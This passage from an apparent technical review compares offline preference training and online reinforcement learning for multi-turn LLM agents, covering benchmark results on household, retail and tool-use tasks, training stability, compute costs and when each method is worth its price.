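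These scores are well above ETO's original 68.6% on seen household tasks, but ETO used Llama-2-7B, a much older model. In the HPL experiments, which are a closer match, ETO scored 65.5% on seen tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about ten points below GRPO. The online agents probably benefited from practising in the environment, but they also practised far more than the offline ones.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses 32,000 runs in training, from 250 updates with 16 tasks each and eight runs per task. ETO, by comparison, needed one run for each of its 3,321 household tasks, plus one expert run per task. Nobody seems to have tested whether ETO would catch up with ten times as many tasks, or how well GRPO does after only 3,321 runs.

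Offline methods do not always need fewer model calls, however. Online training with 32,000 runs takes 320,000 calls at ten turns per run and 1.6 million at the limit of 50 turns. IPR's step-by-step labels took about 750,000 calls on the same household tasks.

Results also depend on the details of the software. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (HGPO, 2026) had to update its results after a new version of the training framework came out. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization* takes most of its baseline scores from earlier papers. A lead of one or two points over a copied score is therefore hard to interpret.

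### Stability over long runs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, found that GRPO often collapsed suddenly on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They say this happened because randomness in the environment makes comparisons within a group of runs noisier, and because the turns of a run do not contribute equally to its result. PPO trained more stably because its critic estimates the value of each state.

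Ordinary PPO treats every token as a separate action. Within a reply, each step adds one token, but between replies a whole web page may arrive at once, which makes the value harder for the critic to learn. Turn-PPO treats each complete reply as one action and estimates a value once per turn, just before the model replies. It uses no more compute than ordinary PPO, and Li and colleagues report better results with it.

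But GRPO did not collapse in the reruns of GiGPO and HGPO, which also included WebShop. One possible reason is that the systems present the history differently. Li and colleagues built on RAGEN, a framework that joins a whole run into one long text, while the GiGPO protocol gives the model only the two most recent steps. The models also differed, so the collapses do not show that GRPO is generally unsuitable for agents.

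As in the analysis by Pernot and Retault, a critic also helps less when most turns matter.

Offline methods can also be unstable. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared GRPO, DPO and a related method called CPO in a grid world and a shared-control racing game. DPO and CPO could make the policy worse when the rejected examples were not valid negatives. They also struggled to recover several different behaviors from the pretrained model. Adding an imitation loss to GRPO made it more robust in some tests. Both tasks are far from natural conversation, but the finding about rejected examples agrees with the DMPO experiments, where cleaning up the rejected runs helped more than changing the loss.

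### The closest thing to a matched test

Chen and Yuille compared offline and online training with the same base models, expert data and tests. These are success rates on τ-bench retail, the customer-service test:

| Qwen3.5 model | Supervised fine-tuning | ETO | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 18.0% | 28.5% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| 4B | 20.4% | 32.6% | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| 9B | 21.7% | 20.9% | 40.0% | 41.4% |

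At every model size, GRPO beat DPO trained on whole runs but lost to Agentic-DPO, which trains on single actions. The gap between GRPO and Agentic-DPO is small, since most scores vary by two or three points between seeds, but Agentic-DPO led at all three sizes. How the preference pairs are built may matter as much as whether the data are fresh.

On StableToolBench, GRPO trailed Agentic-DPO by about five points and never beat ETO. It used groups of only four runs, and it learns nothing from a group whose runs all succeed or all fail. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups, compared with 16% at a success rate of 40%. This could explain why GRPO did comparatively badly on StableToolBench, where scores were near 90%. Groups of eight would have had this problem less often but needed more compute. Part of Agentic-DPO's lead may also come from its varied formats.

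The study reports time per training step rather than the total number of runs or total compute, so the budgets are not matched. No published study seems to have matched both totals between offline preference training and online reinforcement learning for multi-turn agents.

### What fresh conversations cost

*EmoDistill* (2026), a study of negotiation agents, estimates how long online training would take. A simulated negotiation takes about 75 seconds, and a judge model needs about 10 seconds to score each of its 18 turns. One update on 16 new negotiations would take 68 minutes if they ran one after another. By the paper's estimate, online training is roughly 130 times slower than its own offline method, which reuses recorded negotiations and their scores. Running the negotiations in parallel would take less time but would not reduce the number of model calls.

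*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) used offline training for a collaborative dialogue task because PPO with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters would have exceeded the budget. DPO's gains were fragile, and supervised fine-tuning and IPO often made the agents worse at the task.

Online training can also use DPO. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this adds only a reward model to what offline DPO needs. A program that checks the result can replace the reward model. *When and What to Teach* (2026) trains web agents on only a few selected turns from each new run. On a set of small web tasks, this matched or beat training on whole runs at all three turn limits tested, with much less compute.

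### When each approach makes sense

Offline training is a reasonable choice when a mistake in the environment has real consequences, as with payments, bookings or medical advice. It also suits conversations with people, because recordings capture how real users reacted, and nobody can rerun those users thousands of times. For research agents, which make many searches in every run, *OffSeeker* (2026) scored several runs per task once, paired the best two with the worst two, and trained on about 21,000 pairs without further searches.

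A small data budget also favours offline training. A critic needs data before it becomes useful, as the SWEET-RL result with 3,000 conversations shows, and fresh samples made little difference in the protein experiment when there were only 100. But the offline data must cover the situations that matter. Chen and Yuille say that tasks requiring exploration far beyond the expert runs may still need online training.

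Online training is the better choice when runs need few resources, the environment can be reset exactly and a program can check success. Code, tool-assisted mathematics and simulated websites often meet these conditions. It helps most when the logs don't contain the best strategy. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Minecraft agent to choose between high-level commands and direct mouse and keyboard control. They fine-tuned it on examples of both, then rewarded correct single actions, and finally used multi-turn GRPO with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for long outputs. The agent practised on 30 tasks and did well across more than 800. They did not compare it with a DPO-trained agent.

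A model that almost never succeeds isn't ready for online training with a success-or-failure reward. If it succeeds in 1% of runs, a group of eight runs contains a success only 8% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning or training on offline preference pairs can first raise the success rate, and online training can then continue from that model, as it did in *CollabLLM*.

A small pilot can show whether this second stage is worth paying for. One could run the current model eight times on each of 100 training tasks, count the tasks with the mixed results that GRPO needs, and measure the price of a run. At 2 cents each, 32,000 runs cost $640, and at $1 each they cost $32,000. If that is affordable, in a fair trial both methods start from the same model, use the same number of runs (a few thousand), and are tested at several points. If the online model is still improving when the offline one has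 levelled off, more runs are probably worth buying.
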